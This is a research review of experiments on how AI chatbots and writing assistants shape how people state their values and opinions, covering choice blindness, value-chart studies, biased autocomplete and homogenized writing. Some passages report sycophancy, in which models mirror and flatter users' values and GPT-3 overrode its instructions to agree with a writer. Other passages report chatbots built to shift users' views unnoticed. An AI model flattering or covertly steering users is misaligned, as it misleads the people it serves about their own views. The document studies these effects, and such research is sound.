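To estimate *q*, researchers have to knowingly offer people wrong statements. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a way to do this with stage magic. In their first experiment, published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters sometimes handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People often gave reasons without noticing the switch. The researchers call this choice blindness.

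Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, applied the trick to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The statements were general principles for some participants and current controversies for others, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page, a glued strip with some of the original statements came away and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. Participants then read out three statements, two of them reversed. For each one, the experimenter summed up their position in a question ("so you do agree that...?") and asked them to explain it.

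Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers or called them suspicious afterwards. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Based on how independent raters judged the explanations without knowing the original answers, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants noticed more reversals when they held strong opinions on the issue, but they still missed 31.4% of those where their original rating was at the very end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others.

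The explanations are as troubling as the missed reversals, because an interviewer who doubts a yes will usually ask for reasons, and these participants had reasons, often good ones. Hall and colleagues add that if people had moral gut feelings about such statements, the reversed ones ought to have felt wrong. This is also an objection to Gendlin, though he could answer that people filling in a survey in a park were not consulting a felt sense.

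The trick also works on political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) surveyed Swedish voters on 12 campaign issues before the 2010 election and altered the answers of 113 of them. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% endorsed a total score that put them in the opposite political camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards that camp by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 in a group whose answers were not altered.

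*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the survey in Argentina with 56 people on the streets of Buenos Aires and about 3,100 online. Participants missed more than half of the altered answers, but nobody on the street switched candidates, and online participants with altered answers switched barely more often than the others. Some of those interviewed said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side, and others said the questions had not captured their beliefs. The contrast with Sweden may come partly from the measurements, since the Swedish researchers also recorded small shifts in voting intention along a line.

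The table applies the 1/(1 + *q*) formula to these surveys. It assumes that people accept all their genuine answers, which makes their acceptance look as informative as it could be.

| Survey | Altered answers that people let stand | Chance that an accepted answer is genuine, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Moral opinions, Sweden | 53% | 65% |
| Election issues, Sweden | 78% | 56% |
| Election issues, Buenos Aires streets | 60% | 63% |
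| Election issues, Argentina online | 55% | 65% |

These percentages don't carry over directly to chatbots. The participants saw what looked like their own pen marks, and anyone can misread a form, so they had good reason to accept the answers as theirs. Chatbot users know they didn't write the chatbot's sentence. But the mechanism may be similar. *Depolarizing American voters*, a choice-blindness study, suggests that people interpret their survey responses and infer the reasons behind them. Someone who reads a card describing "her" value could do the same.

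The Argentine experiment also gives Gendlin some support. Online participants rated their confidence in each answer before saying whether they wanted to change it, and they were less confident in the altered answers, even the ones they went on to accept. Rieznik and colleagues conclude that participants had unconsciously detected the deception. If so, they had a felt sense that something was wrong, but it was too faint to make them object. But people may simply be less confident in lukewarm answers, and the program always moved altered answers to just across the midpoint of the scale.

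### A description that fits everyone

A wording can also be true of a person only because it is true of almost everyone. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students a personality test and, a week later, handing each what looked like an individual result. Every student received the same text, which Forer had taken largely from an astrology book. It described them as wanting to be liked, being critical of themselves and having abilities they had not yet used. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5.

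They were right that the text described them, since most people do want to be liked, but wrong to think that it described them in particular. "You care about being present with your pupils" may likewise fit most teachers, so a teacher who recognises herself in it may have learned little about why she, unlike a colleague, refused the headship. Participants in Klingefjord and colleagues' trial picked cards written for other scenarios as often as those written for their own, so the cards may have been similarly general.

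### Writing that people approve as their own

Forer's students and the Swedish voters were tricked, but people who use AI to write down an opinion can read the text, compare it with what they think and change it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 British adults the chance to do all three.

Each writer responded to three political statements, first with a number from 0 to 100, then bullet points, then a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from one of these responses. The researchers asked the writer to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected her opinion, and to say which of the two paragraphs she would rather use to explain her view to someone.

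Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and mostly in small ways. They preferred it to their own in 63.0% of cases, and in 52.1% of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

A separate group of 10,017 readers, who were not told that AI might be involved, then rated the paragraphs on 29 measures. Writers seemed more extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and slightly less open to changing their minds in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the ones they wrote themselves. Readers also found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and much more informative, and thought the writers were richer and better educated. All three models had much the same effects. The average distortion was about half as large when the model reworked the writer's full paragraph.

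Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that the AI's paragraphs conveyed how strongly the writers felt better than their own writing did. Most writers also said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did so.

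Warnings didn't help in a follow-up with 669 new writers. About three-quarters of them had to click through a pop-up before editing and again before choosing. Some of the pop-ups included a warning that AI tends to make a writer's opinions seem more extreme, though this kind of warning doesn't show which sentences go too far. Writers who saw a pop-up edited no more than those who saw none, and preferred the AI's paragraph about as often.

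Changing what the model offered had more effect. With another 769 writers, the researchers generated several paragraphs at a time and used earlier reader ratings to pick the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's own. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%, probably because the paragraphs that represented their stance more faithfully also sounded less clear and confident.

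The added confidence matters when someone is still working out a value. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained the most, about 18 points, while those who already sounded confident gained fewer than three, so the writers came to seem more alike. But hesitation can accurately reflect what a person thinks. If the teacher is only half convinced that she cares about being present, a sentence that makes her sound fully convinced is inaccurate, even though she may well prefer it.

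Other people may encourage someone to keep a chatbot's wording of her values. In a game with real money, 802 readers entrusted more to people who wrote their paragraphs with AI help than to people who wrote without it, and nearly 8,000 other readers found the AI-assisted paragraphs more persuasive. Both effects were larger where the AI had distorted more. Friends may therefore respond more warmly to a value told in a chatbot's words than to the same value told haltingly, which gives her a reason to keep the words whether or not they fit.

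The writers had little at stake, and people have values about more than politics. Röttger and colleagues measured how writers came across, not whether their opinions changed, as they have in other experiments on writing with AI. The preference for the AI's paragraph is also hard to interpret because the only alternative was less polished, so a writer who cared mainly about sounding good would have made the same choice as one who cared about accuracy.

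### A month of chat and a chart of values

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, came closer to the teacher's situation by showing people an AI's account of their values. For about a month, 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, about work, food, games and worries. They also filled in a 57-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers 19 values, and a language model answered the same questions for each of them using the chats.

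Before seeing any charts, participants read four AI-written answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society, and rated how well each answer matched what they would say. One answer drew on the participant's chats, another on her questionnaire scores, a third on the opposite of her values and a fourth on random values. Participants weren't told which was which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the chat-based answers averaged 77, the questionnaire-based ones 73, the random ones 51 and the opposite ones 35.

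So people reject wrong wordings, at least when they are very wrong. They did this best on questions they had written themselves to vet new friends, where the opposite answers averaged only 25. Answers built from random values got middling scores, sometimes because participants found them "nice" or general enough to cover any value, which recalls Forer's astrology text. Tone also affected the ratings, because the chat-based answers imitated each participant's style and some people recognised their own turns of phrase.

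The model's questionnaire answers agreed moderately with the participants' own, with a rank correlation of about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Of the individual answers, 30.1% matched exactly and 63.6% were within one point on the six-point scale. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two people answering at random would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and more often if both favoured the same end of the scale. On independence of thought, for example, the model was within a point 75% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was almost zero (0.01). Probably nearly everyone rated that value highly, so a model could have scored as well by guessing "high" for all of them.

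The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, compared with the participants' own answers. Yun and colleagues suspect this bias came from its training data. The conversations may have added to it, since only 6% of their topics concerned culture, and people telling a friend about their week talk mostly about their own decisions.

Participants then compared two charts without knowing which came from the questionnaire and which from the model. Fifteen chose the chart of their own answers and five chose the model's. Afterwards they could read the model's reasoning for every question. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) report that some participants revised their self-understanding "on the spot" as they read. The paper calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output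 too readily, and reports that several participants noticed it in themselves while it was happening.

One of them was a doctoral student who had rated the importance of living in a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." The model's only evidence was his silence, and few people bring up national security when a chatbot asks about their evening.

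### When the chart and the person disagree

The model may have talked the doctoral student out of a value he held, or his questionnaire answer may have been wrong from the start. He remarked that people answer surveys in ways that make them feel better, and that the model might have picked up what he really believed instead of what he wanted to believe.

Other participants found errors in their own answers. A marketer who preferred the model's chart realised she had misread some of the questions about leadership. A Korean consultant said that people in her country tend to pick middle answers, and that she would be more opinionated if she took the survey again. A literature student struggled with the phrase "secure and stable" because she worried that agreeing would make her sound like a Republican. In such cases, a gap between the two charts may come from the questionnaire.

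Sometimes the error was more likely the model's. It rated wealth as having little importance to one man partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave a business analyst the top score for wanting to avoid shame after she joked that she lived as if embarrassed to exist. She had given herself 3, explaining that she didn't much care what other people thought of her.

A person's rating of their own values and a model's rating can differ and both be right. One historian rated caring for nature 5 out of 6 in a questionnaire, while the model rated it 2 based on her chats, which contained only what she did. She thought the difference was fair, because she cares a lot about nature but does little for it.

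Neither the size nor the consistency of a gap therefore shows which side is wrong. If the model rates self-direction higher than most participants do, it may be overestimating, or young people may understate how much they like going their own way. Asking participants which chart they prefer doesn't settle this, because their ability to recognise themselves is what is in question. To decide between the charts, researchers would need independent evidence, such as a diary from before the study or a friend's account of how the person behaves.

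Researchers would need to collect evidence of a participant's conduct before he reads the model's reasons, because the reasons could change how he acts. If a doctoral student stops following news about defence because the model has persuaded him that he doesn't care about it, his conduct will match the model's chart. A researcher who checks later will find the chart accurate, even if it was wrong when the model produced it.

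### Which endorsements carry more weight

An endorsement is stronger evidence if the person has first rejected other wordings, especially close and equally attractive ones. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study easily rejected the opposite of their values, but that gives little indication of how they would have responded to wording that was only slightly wrong. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study had their own paragraph as an alternative, but its style was less attractive.

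A person's correction is often better evidence than their agreement. The woman in Klingefjord and colleagues' printed interview responded to her card with "Yes exactly" and then said that it should apply only to Christians. She would have agreed with Forer's text too. Her objection shows that she was comparing the card with something the model had not supplied, and it revealed more about her than the card did.

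A delay helps because the pleasure of a well-written sentence fades, and so does the wish to please whoever offered it. But the later agreement is not independent of the first. According to Lund University's *The Choice Blindness Lab*, people change their preferences based on what they believe they chose before, even when that belief is false. If the teacher rereads her card after a month and still agrees, it may be because she remembers agreeing before. It would be stronger evidence if someone who had not seen the card asked her why she turned the job down, and she gave the same account in her own words.

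Examples from a person's own life can be the strongest evidence that a statement reflects her values, while general reasons are very weak evidence. The people in the Swedish park gave coherent arguments for positions they had rejected minutes before. An honest person can make up an argument about surveillance on the spot, but not a vote she cast four years ago. In the Swedish election study, about half of the participants who weren't swayed by the altered score cited their political identity or past votes.

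Because memory is selective, an interviewer would have to ask the teacher about both afternoons that fit the sentence and afternoons that don't. The best examples are ones she never mentioned to the chatbot, such as the day she kept an inspector waiting in the corridor while a girl finished reading to her.

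## How conversations with AI shift what people say they value

When the teacher compares the chatbot's sentence with afternoons from her own life, their conversation may already have changed which afternoons come to mind and how much they matter to her. If so, the sentence could fit her priorities this evening better than the ones she had last week. Researchers look for such changes by randomly assigning people to different kinds of AI help, then asking what they value or where they stand on an issue.

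### Chatbots told not to recommend anything

In many of these experiments, the researchers set up the AI system to take a side. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, told theirs to leave the decision to the user. They recruited 200 adults in the United States, who each completed three rounds in about half an hour. In each round, participants read a dilemma posted on Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and answered a different third of the 57 questions in Schwartz's questionnaire. In a trial run with 100 other people, scores from each third closely matched scores from the whole questionnaire.

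All three dilemmas set someone's own plans against what other people need or expect. In one, a person is offered a better-paid job in another city, but they and their partner prefer the city they live in now. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old pays half the household's rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability. He has just signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours away.

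The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, without knowing which one. Hidden instructions told the model to be a "thinking partner" that helps people reason, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions named no values and told the model not to argue for any. Each conversation opened with the same prewritten message, asking what was worth weighing, so the model couldn't begin by agreeing with the participant. The conversation then continued freely until the participant had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed.

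The other 50 participants, the control group, read a fixed passage of about 350 words on the same screen and couldn't reply. Rahman and colleagues had compiled it from the same three models' output, which restated considerations already in the dilemma. In the third round, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI.

### A score for personal and social priorities

Schwartz's scheme groups values into those that concern a person's own interests and those that concern relations with others. The personal ones are openness to change, which covers independence and novelty, and self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. The social ones are conservation, which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which covers care for other people and for the wider world. Rahman and colleagues combined the average ratings into one score:

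personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

The multipliers are the numbers of questions on each side, so the score is the average of the seven personal ratings minus the average of the ten social ones. The remaining two questions in each round belong to neither side. Someone who rates both sides equally scores 0. Rating everything high doesn't raise the score, because both averages rise together.

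This score may change just because people read dilemmas and answer questions, so the researchers subtracted the control group's change from each chatbot group's change. The invented figures below show the calculation.

| | Personal average | Social average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group, first round | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Chatbot group, second round | 4.3 | 4.2 | +0.1 |
| Control group, first round | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
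| Control group, second round | 4.1 | 4.4 | −0.3 |

The chatbot group has moved by 0.5 points on the six-point scale and the control group by 0.1, so the estimated effect of the conversation is 0.4 points. The real analysis also adjusted for which dilemma and which third of the questionnaire each person had in each round.

### How far people moved, and for how long

All three chatbot groups moved towards personal focus relative to the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. A participant who marked three of the seven personal questions one step higher and changed nothing else would move by 0.43 points. These effects are between 0.37 and 0.51 of the standard deviation of participants' starting scores (the *d* in such studies). Rahman and colleagues point out that effects of about this size in earlier experiments required exercises that openly named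 or challenged particular values.

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, as people gave more weight to achievement and power after the conversation. Their ratings for self-transcendence, which reflect concern for others, fell by 0.2 points at most. The average participant started on the social side of the scale, and the chatbot groups ended the second round on the personal side.

Participants also rated the chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. They liked all three models, but their ratings didn't predict whose stated values shifted. Together the seven measures accounted for 7.5% of the variation in the shift, which could easily be chance. The sample of 150 may have been too small to detect a weak link, but users will learn little about whether a chatbot has affected them by asking themselves whether they trust it.

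By the third round, the chatbot groups differed from the control group by only −0.06 to +0.08, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Roughly a third of the gap closed because the control group's scores rose by 0.11 between the second and third rounds, and the rest closed because the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. The chatbot groups were still somewhat closer to the personal side than when they began. Perhaps three dilemmas in a row about people whose plans conflict with their families' wishes push everyone that way, and the conversation only sped up the shift.

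### What the comparison leaves open

The people who talked to a chatbot also spent longer on the second round, between 12 and 14 minutes compared with 9 for the control group, and had to put their thoughts into words several times. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of the extra time and thought. Ten minutes of talking with a friend or writing in a notebook might have shifted people's views as much. The models could also introduce considerations that the dilemma hadn't mentioned, while the control group's passage contained none.

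The researchers suspect that the direction of the shift reflects the models' own leanings. Earlier studies have found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated and wealthy societies, which put more weight on autonomy and achievement. This is plausible, and it would explain why three companies' models moved participants in the same direction. The choice of dilemmas could also explain it. Each was written by someone whose own wishes might give way to other people's, and anyone helping to think through such a case is likely to ask what that person wants. If the researchers had used posts by people who had neglected their families for work, the same models might have moved participants towards social focus.

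The experiment also doesn't show whether the shift changed anyone's advice. Rahman and colleagues compared the texts' wording and meaning, but did not score whether each one told the 23-year-old to put himself or his family first. A participant could have rated achievement higher and still advised him to stay at home.

The participants also considered other people's dilemmas, which the researchers chose so that everybody would face the same conflict with the same stakes. The researchers suggest that an effect might be larger for people's own dilemmas, because they would talk for longer and disclose more. It might also be smaller, because a teacher with ten years in the classroom has far more knowledge to weigh against a chatbot's emphasis than somebody who learned of a stranger's tenancy agreement two minutes ago.

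### Autocomplete that takes a side

People's opinions have also shifted in experiments where the AI system was set up to promote a particular view. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The assistant affected both what people wrote, as judged by 500 independent raters, and what they said about social media in a survey afterwards.

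*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this to other topics in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant might complete the sentence with an argument that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment.

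Participants who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than those who wrote without it. Most people who had the assistant did not notice the bias, and about three-quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Williams-Ceci and colleagues also tried warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, but the warnings made no difference.

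People often hold opinions on the death penalty because of their values, but such an opinion is not itself a value in the sense that matters for the teacher. Somebody who cares about mercy can change her mind about a sentence or a law and still care about mercy. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how text on a screen affects people than of what happens to their values. They do show that people can read text that steadily pushes them in one direction without noticing the push. Such a push would presumably be harder to notice in the interview studies, where the model has no assigned position.

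### Which considerations come up

A chatbot can affect a judgement without arguing for anything, because it influences what the user thinks about before she judges. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in writing. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant, playing each a recording of their session. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

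The interviewees had usually begun with their own memories, such as friends they had made during the pandemic. When they paused for a second or two, a suggestion appeared and they read it. One described the effect as "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". People checked whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort than working out what they thought, and then added examples from their own lives. They often kept a suggested sentence because it didn't contradict their views. One participant had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up writing about fake news, mental health and harassment, and explained that the suggestions "weren't wrong".

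The logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it. For example, if 20% of writers raised loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, about 50% would have raised it after seeing one. When Bhat and colleagues counted only text that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would take the 20% to about 29%.

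These factors overstate the assistant's influence to some extent, since it continued what the writer had begun, so somebody already writing about loneliness would see suggestions about loneliness. The difference between the two assistants is firmer evidence, because people were randomly assigned to one or the other. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and isolation, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

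Writers nevertheless felt in control. They could reject or rewrite any suggestion, and several said this was why they had not been influenced. One said he felt no pressure "as I can always change it", although he recognised that he had moved away from his original neutral position. But writers couldn't control which ideas the assistant left out or the order in which it offered the others. Even the suggestions they rejected had an effect. One participant who disliked the favourable assistant spent her essay answering its points.

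The teacher was in a similar position. The chatbot asked about the boy, and her mother's illness dropped out of the conversation. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the models may also have focused more on the stranger's career than on his family, and participants may have weighed what the conversation covered. Testing this would require counting how many of each model's questions concerned the personal side and checking whether participants who were asked more of these questions moved further. The paper does not report such a count.

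The effect could be weaker in a conversation than with autocomplete. Bhat and colleagues chose frequent suggestions at the cursor because these make the process easy to see, and they caution that a chat may interrupt people less. Users don't have to read a reply while they are writing a sentence. On the other hand, the chatbot's questions come before the user has written anything.

### Borrowed words

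People also use a chatbot's wording in their own writing. Two texts about the same dilemma will share some vocabulary anyway, so Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with the chatbot's messages to that participant and with the same model's messages to another participant about the same dilemma. Word overlap was five to seven percentage points higher with the messages from the participant's own conversation, and the advice was also closer to those messages in meaning. Participants rarely copied phrases. The longest run of shared words averaged fewer than two after the researchers removed common words like "the".

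This is good evidence that people take up the language of a particular exchange, but much weaker evidence that the borrowed language changes their priorities. Participants who reused more of the chatbot's wording did not move further towards personal focus, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that borrowing doesn't establish how the shift came about. The autocomplete experiments suggest the same, since people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions also moved towards its position, according to Science News. Their movement is more surprising because they were probably the people who disagreed with the assistant most.

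But borrowed words may matter to someone articulating a value in a way that neither experiment could measure. On Taylor's view, adopting the word "present" could change what the teacher values even if her scores on all 57 questions stayed the same.

### Inferring an attitude from one's own writing

In 1972 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. Someone who has just written a page in favour of abolishing the death penalty with an AI assistant's help may conclude that she opposes the death penalty, forgetting how much of the page came from the assistant. Related research has found that people who adjust a message to suit an audience later remember its subject the way they described it.

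Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed some participants an AI assistant's biased suggestions as plain text to read, and gave others the suggestions as they wrote. Attitudes shifted in both groups, but they shifted more among people who received the suggestions while writing. The researchers take this as a sign that part of the influence comes from people working biased views into their own writing.

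The stronger effect of live suggestions could mean that people infer their attitudes from the essays they write, but it could equally mean that the assistant led them to think mostly about one side of the case. Live suggestions arrive while a writer is deciding what to say next, so they influence which ideas she considers more than a finished text does. People who accepted no suggestions also changed their views, which supports the second explanation, at least as part of the cause.

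The choice-blindness experiments isolate the inference better. When Hall and colleagues secretly altered Swedish voters' survey answers, the voters moved towards the other political camp. Nobody had given them new arguments, and only their beliefs about what they had said had changed.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, everyone, including the control group, wrote advice just before answering the questionnaire, so the act of writing can't explain the difference between the groups. The content of the advice might. If the chatbot led people to tell the young man to follow his own ambitions, they may have inferred from their advice that ambition mattered to them. The researchers could test this by having half the participants answer the questionnaire before writing the advice. If the shift appeared only in participants who wrote the advice first, this inference would be the likely cause.

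Values interviews encourage this kind of inference because, before a participant endorses her card, she has answered the system's questions with several messages that support it.

### Agreement with what the user said first

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. In a conversation about values, a model might therefore confirm whatever the user says first as part of her character. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this in real conversations with Claude, which is made by their employer, Anthropic. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers called for judgement rather than mainly facts. To protect users' privacy, they had another copy of Claude read the conversations and list the values each side expressed.

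Claude supported the user's values in 42.7% of these conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and resisted them in 5.4%. The paper's percentages include the many conversations in which the user expressed no values. In the remaining conversations, Claude supported the user's values about two-thirds of the time and resisted them about one time in twelve.

Huang and colleagues count a value as mirrored when both the user and Claude express it. This happened in 20.1% of supportive exchanges, 15.3% of those where Claude reframed the user's values, and 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. The 15.3% figure suggests that Claude sometimes repeated a user's value while steering them towards another way of seeing things. Huang and colleagues leave open whether mirroring is a proper response to the user or a form of sycophancy.

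Several features of the data limit what we can conclude from these numbers about people like the teacher. The values that users expressed most often were authenticity, efficiency and clarity, and authenticity came up most in marketing copy, fiction and job applications. If someone asks for a clear cover letter and gets one with a remark about clarity, the reply has not reinforced a conviction. The method also matches labels, so it would miss a reply that endorsed the user's value in other words. Nearly all the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

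The biggest gap is that Huang and colleagues could see that a value appeared on both sides of a conversation, but not who expressed it first. They assume that the model usually follows the user, since the user speaks first, but the model can also influence the user. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026) in which people's descriptions of their own personality moved towards the traits that a chatbot displayed. If users sometimes take on a chatbot's values as well, a count of matching values will include some cases where the user echoed the model.

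A language model's tendency to agree with the user can be strong enough to override its instructions. In their 2023 autocomplete experiment, Jakesch and colleagues first assigned GPT-3 an opinion in a single instruction at the start. When a test writer argued firmly for the other side, its text agreed with the writer instead. To keep the model to its assigned opinion, they had to insert a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence.

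Rahman and colleagues found that the groups became less social, a shift that mirroring would not produce. A chatbot that agreed with everyone should reinforce each person's existing leaning, and since the average participant began on the social side, the groups should have become more social if they moved at all. The ready-made opening message may have helped to prevent mirroring, although participants could reveal their leanings in any later message.

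Outside the laboratory, people do begin with their own statement of what they value, often a poor one. The woman in Klingefjord and colleagues' printed interview opened with a slogan, and the teacher opened with "I didn't want the stress." A chatbot that agreed with the teacher would tell her that she cares about protecting her health, and she might never mention the boy in the corridor. Mirroring therefore steers people by ending the search early, and the value it leaves them with can look entirely like their own because they said it first. Mirroring may have other effects too. Rahman and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues (2026). According to its title, sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent.

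### Whether the changes last

None of these experiments shows that a conversation with AI permanently changed anyone's values. The autocomplete studies asked for opinions in a survey after the writing task. Rahman and colleagues followed people for one more task in the same session and could no longer detect a difference from the control group. Psychologists would expect a brief effect if the conversation had only made some concerns come to mind more easily, because recently activated ideas influence judgement less as time passes. A person's broader ranking of values usually changes over years.

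Brief interactions can have longer-lasting effects, at least when they are designed to change people's judgements or values. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues (2026) in which people talked for five minutes to a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgements. The change was still present two weeks later, while neutral chats produced none. Rahman and colleagues also mention a 30-minute exercise, without any AI, designed to make people care more about others, which had detectable effects after four weeks. But people can change their moral judgement about a case without changing the values behind it, and four weeks is short compared with the years over which people live by a value.

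Repeated use may matter more than how long any one effect lasts. A person who talks through every difficult decision with the same chatbot would get the same small push many times. The pushes might add up, she might get used to them, or each might fade before the next arrives. Researchers can't tell which happens from a single session, and Rahman and colleagues call for studies of repeated use. Researchers would also need to record whether people who rate achievement more highly later make different choices.

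A shift that lasts only ten minutes can have lasting effects if the person acts during that time. The teacher might reply to the governors before she closes the window, or approve a values card. The card records how she saw her values at the end of a conversation, when Rahman and colleagues found the largest shift, and other systems may use it for months. Suppose she briefly valued achievement more than usual and accepted the sentence "You care about leaving a mark on the school." Her interest in achievement might fade by the next morning, but the sentence would still be there when she reread the card, and she would have reason to think it expressed her own view.

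## Whether people's values come to sound alike

The teacher may reread her card for months, and so may thousands of other teachers who talked to the same chatbot. If it offered many of them nearly the same sentence, they may now describe what they care about in similar ways. Homogenization means that people's articulations become more alike. Because it is a change in a group, nobody could discover it by reading one teacher's conversation.

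### A shift and a convergence

People's values can shift without converging, and only convergence counts as homogenization. Suppose three people rate the importance of achievement as 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, and after talking to a chatbot they rate it 3, 5 and 7. The average has shifted from 4 to 5, but any two of them are as far apart as before. If they had answered 3.5, 4 and 4.5 instead, their ratings would have converged, because the average gap between two people would have fallen from 2.7 points to 0.7, even though the average rating would have stayed at 4.

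A chatbot that adds the same amount to everyone's score produces a shift. One that draws everyone part of the way towards a target produces convergence:

new score = old score + *k* × (target − old score)

Here *k* is the share of the distance to the target that each person covers, and every gap between two people shrinks to (1 − *k*) of its original size. In the example of convergence, the target is 4 and *k* is 0.75. If the target were 7 and *k* were 0.5, the three people would answer 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5, so their answers would both shift and converge.

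A model can therefore lean heavily towards some values without making its users more alike. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a study of the values that language models prefer in everyday dilemmas, warns that models may amplify some values and suppress others, making people's values more alike. That would happen if models drew all users towards the same set of values, but not if they shifted everyone's values by the same amount in the same direction. A model that mainly agreed with its users might move them further apart.

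People can converge in their wording, their ideas or their values without converging in all three. Two teachers may both say they care about being "present" but hold different values, because one means putting her marking away while a child reads and the other means going to every school match. Two others may explain their refusals with the same idea, that teaching is a personal calling, and still disagree about whether pupils come before family. A teacher who says "I can't stand half-listening" may hold the same value as one who says "children notice where you look", though their sentences have no words in common.

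### Autocomplete in India and the United States

The clearest evidence of convergence concerns wording. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an e-mail asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, and others saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused.

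Agarwal and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched. Without AI, an Indian text and an American one on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. With AI, this rose to 0.54. Texts from the same country also became more alike. To see which group's writing shifted more towards the other's, they compared texts written with AI in one country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, but American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by only 0.12.

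They also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. It was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the e-mail to the boss, which named no dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Guessing "India" every time would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

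The texts about festivals show how this can affect people's descriptions of what matters to them. One participant who wrote unaided about Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and worshipping cows. Another, who accepted suggestions, described "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which would suit almost any festival.

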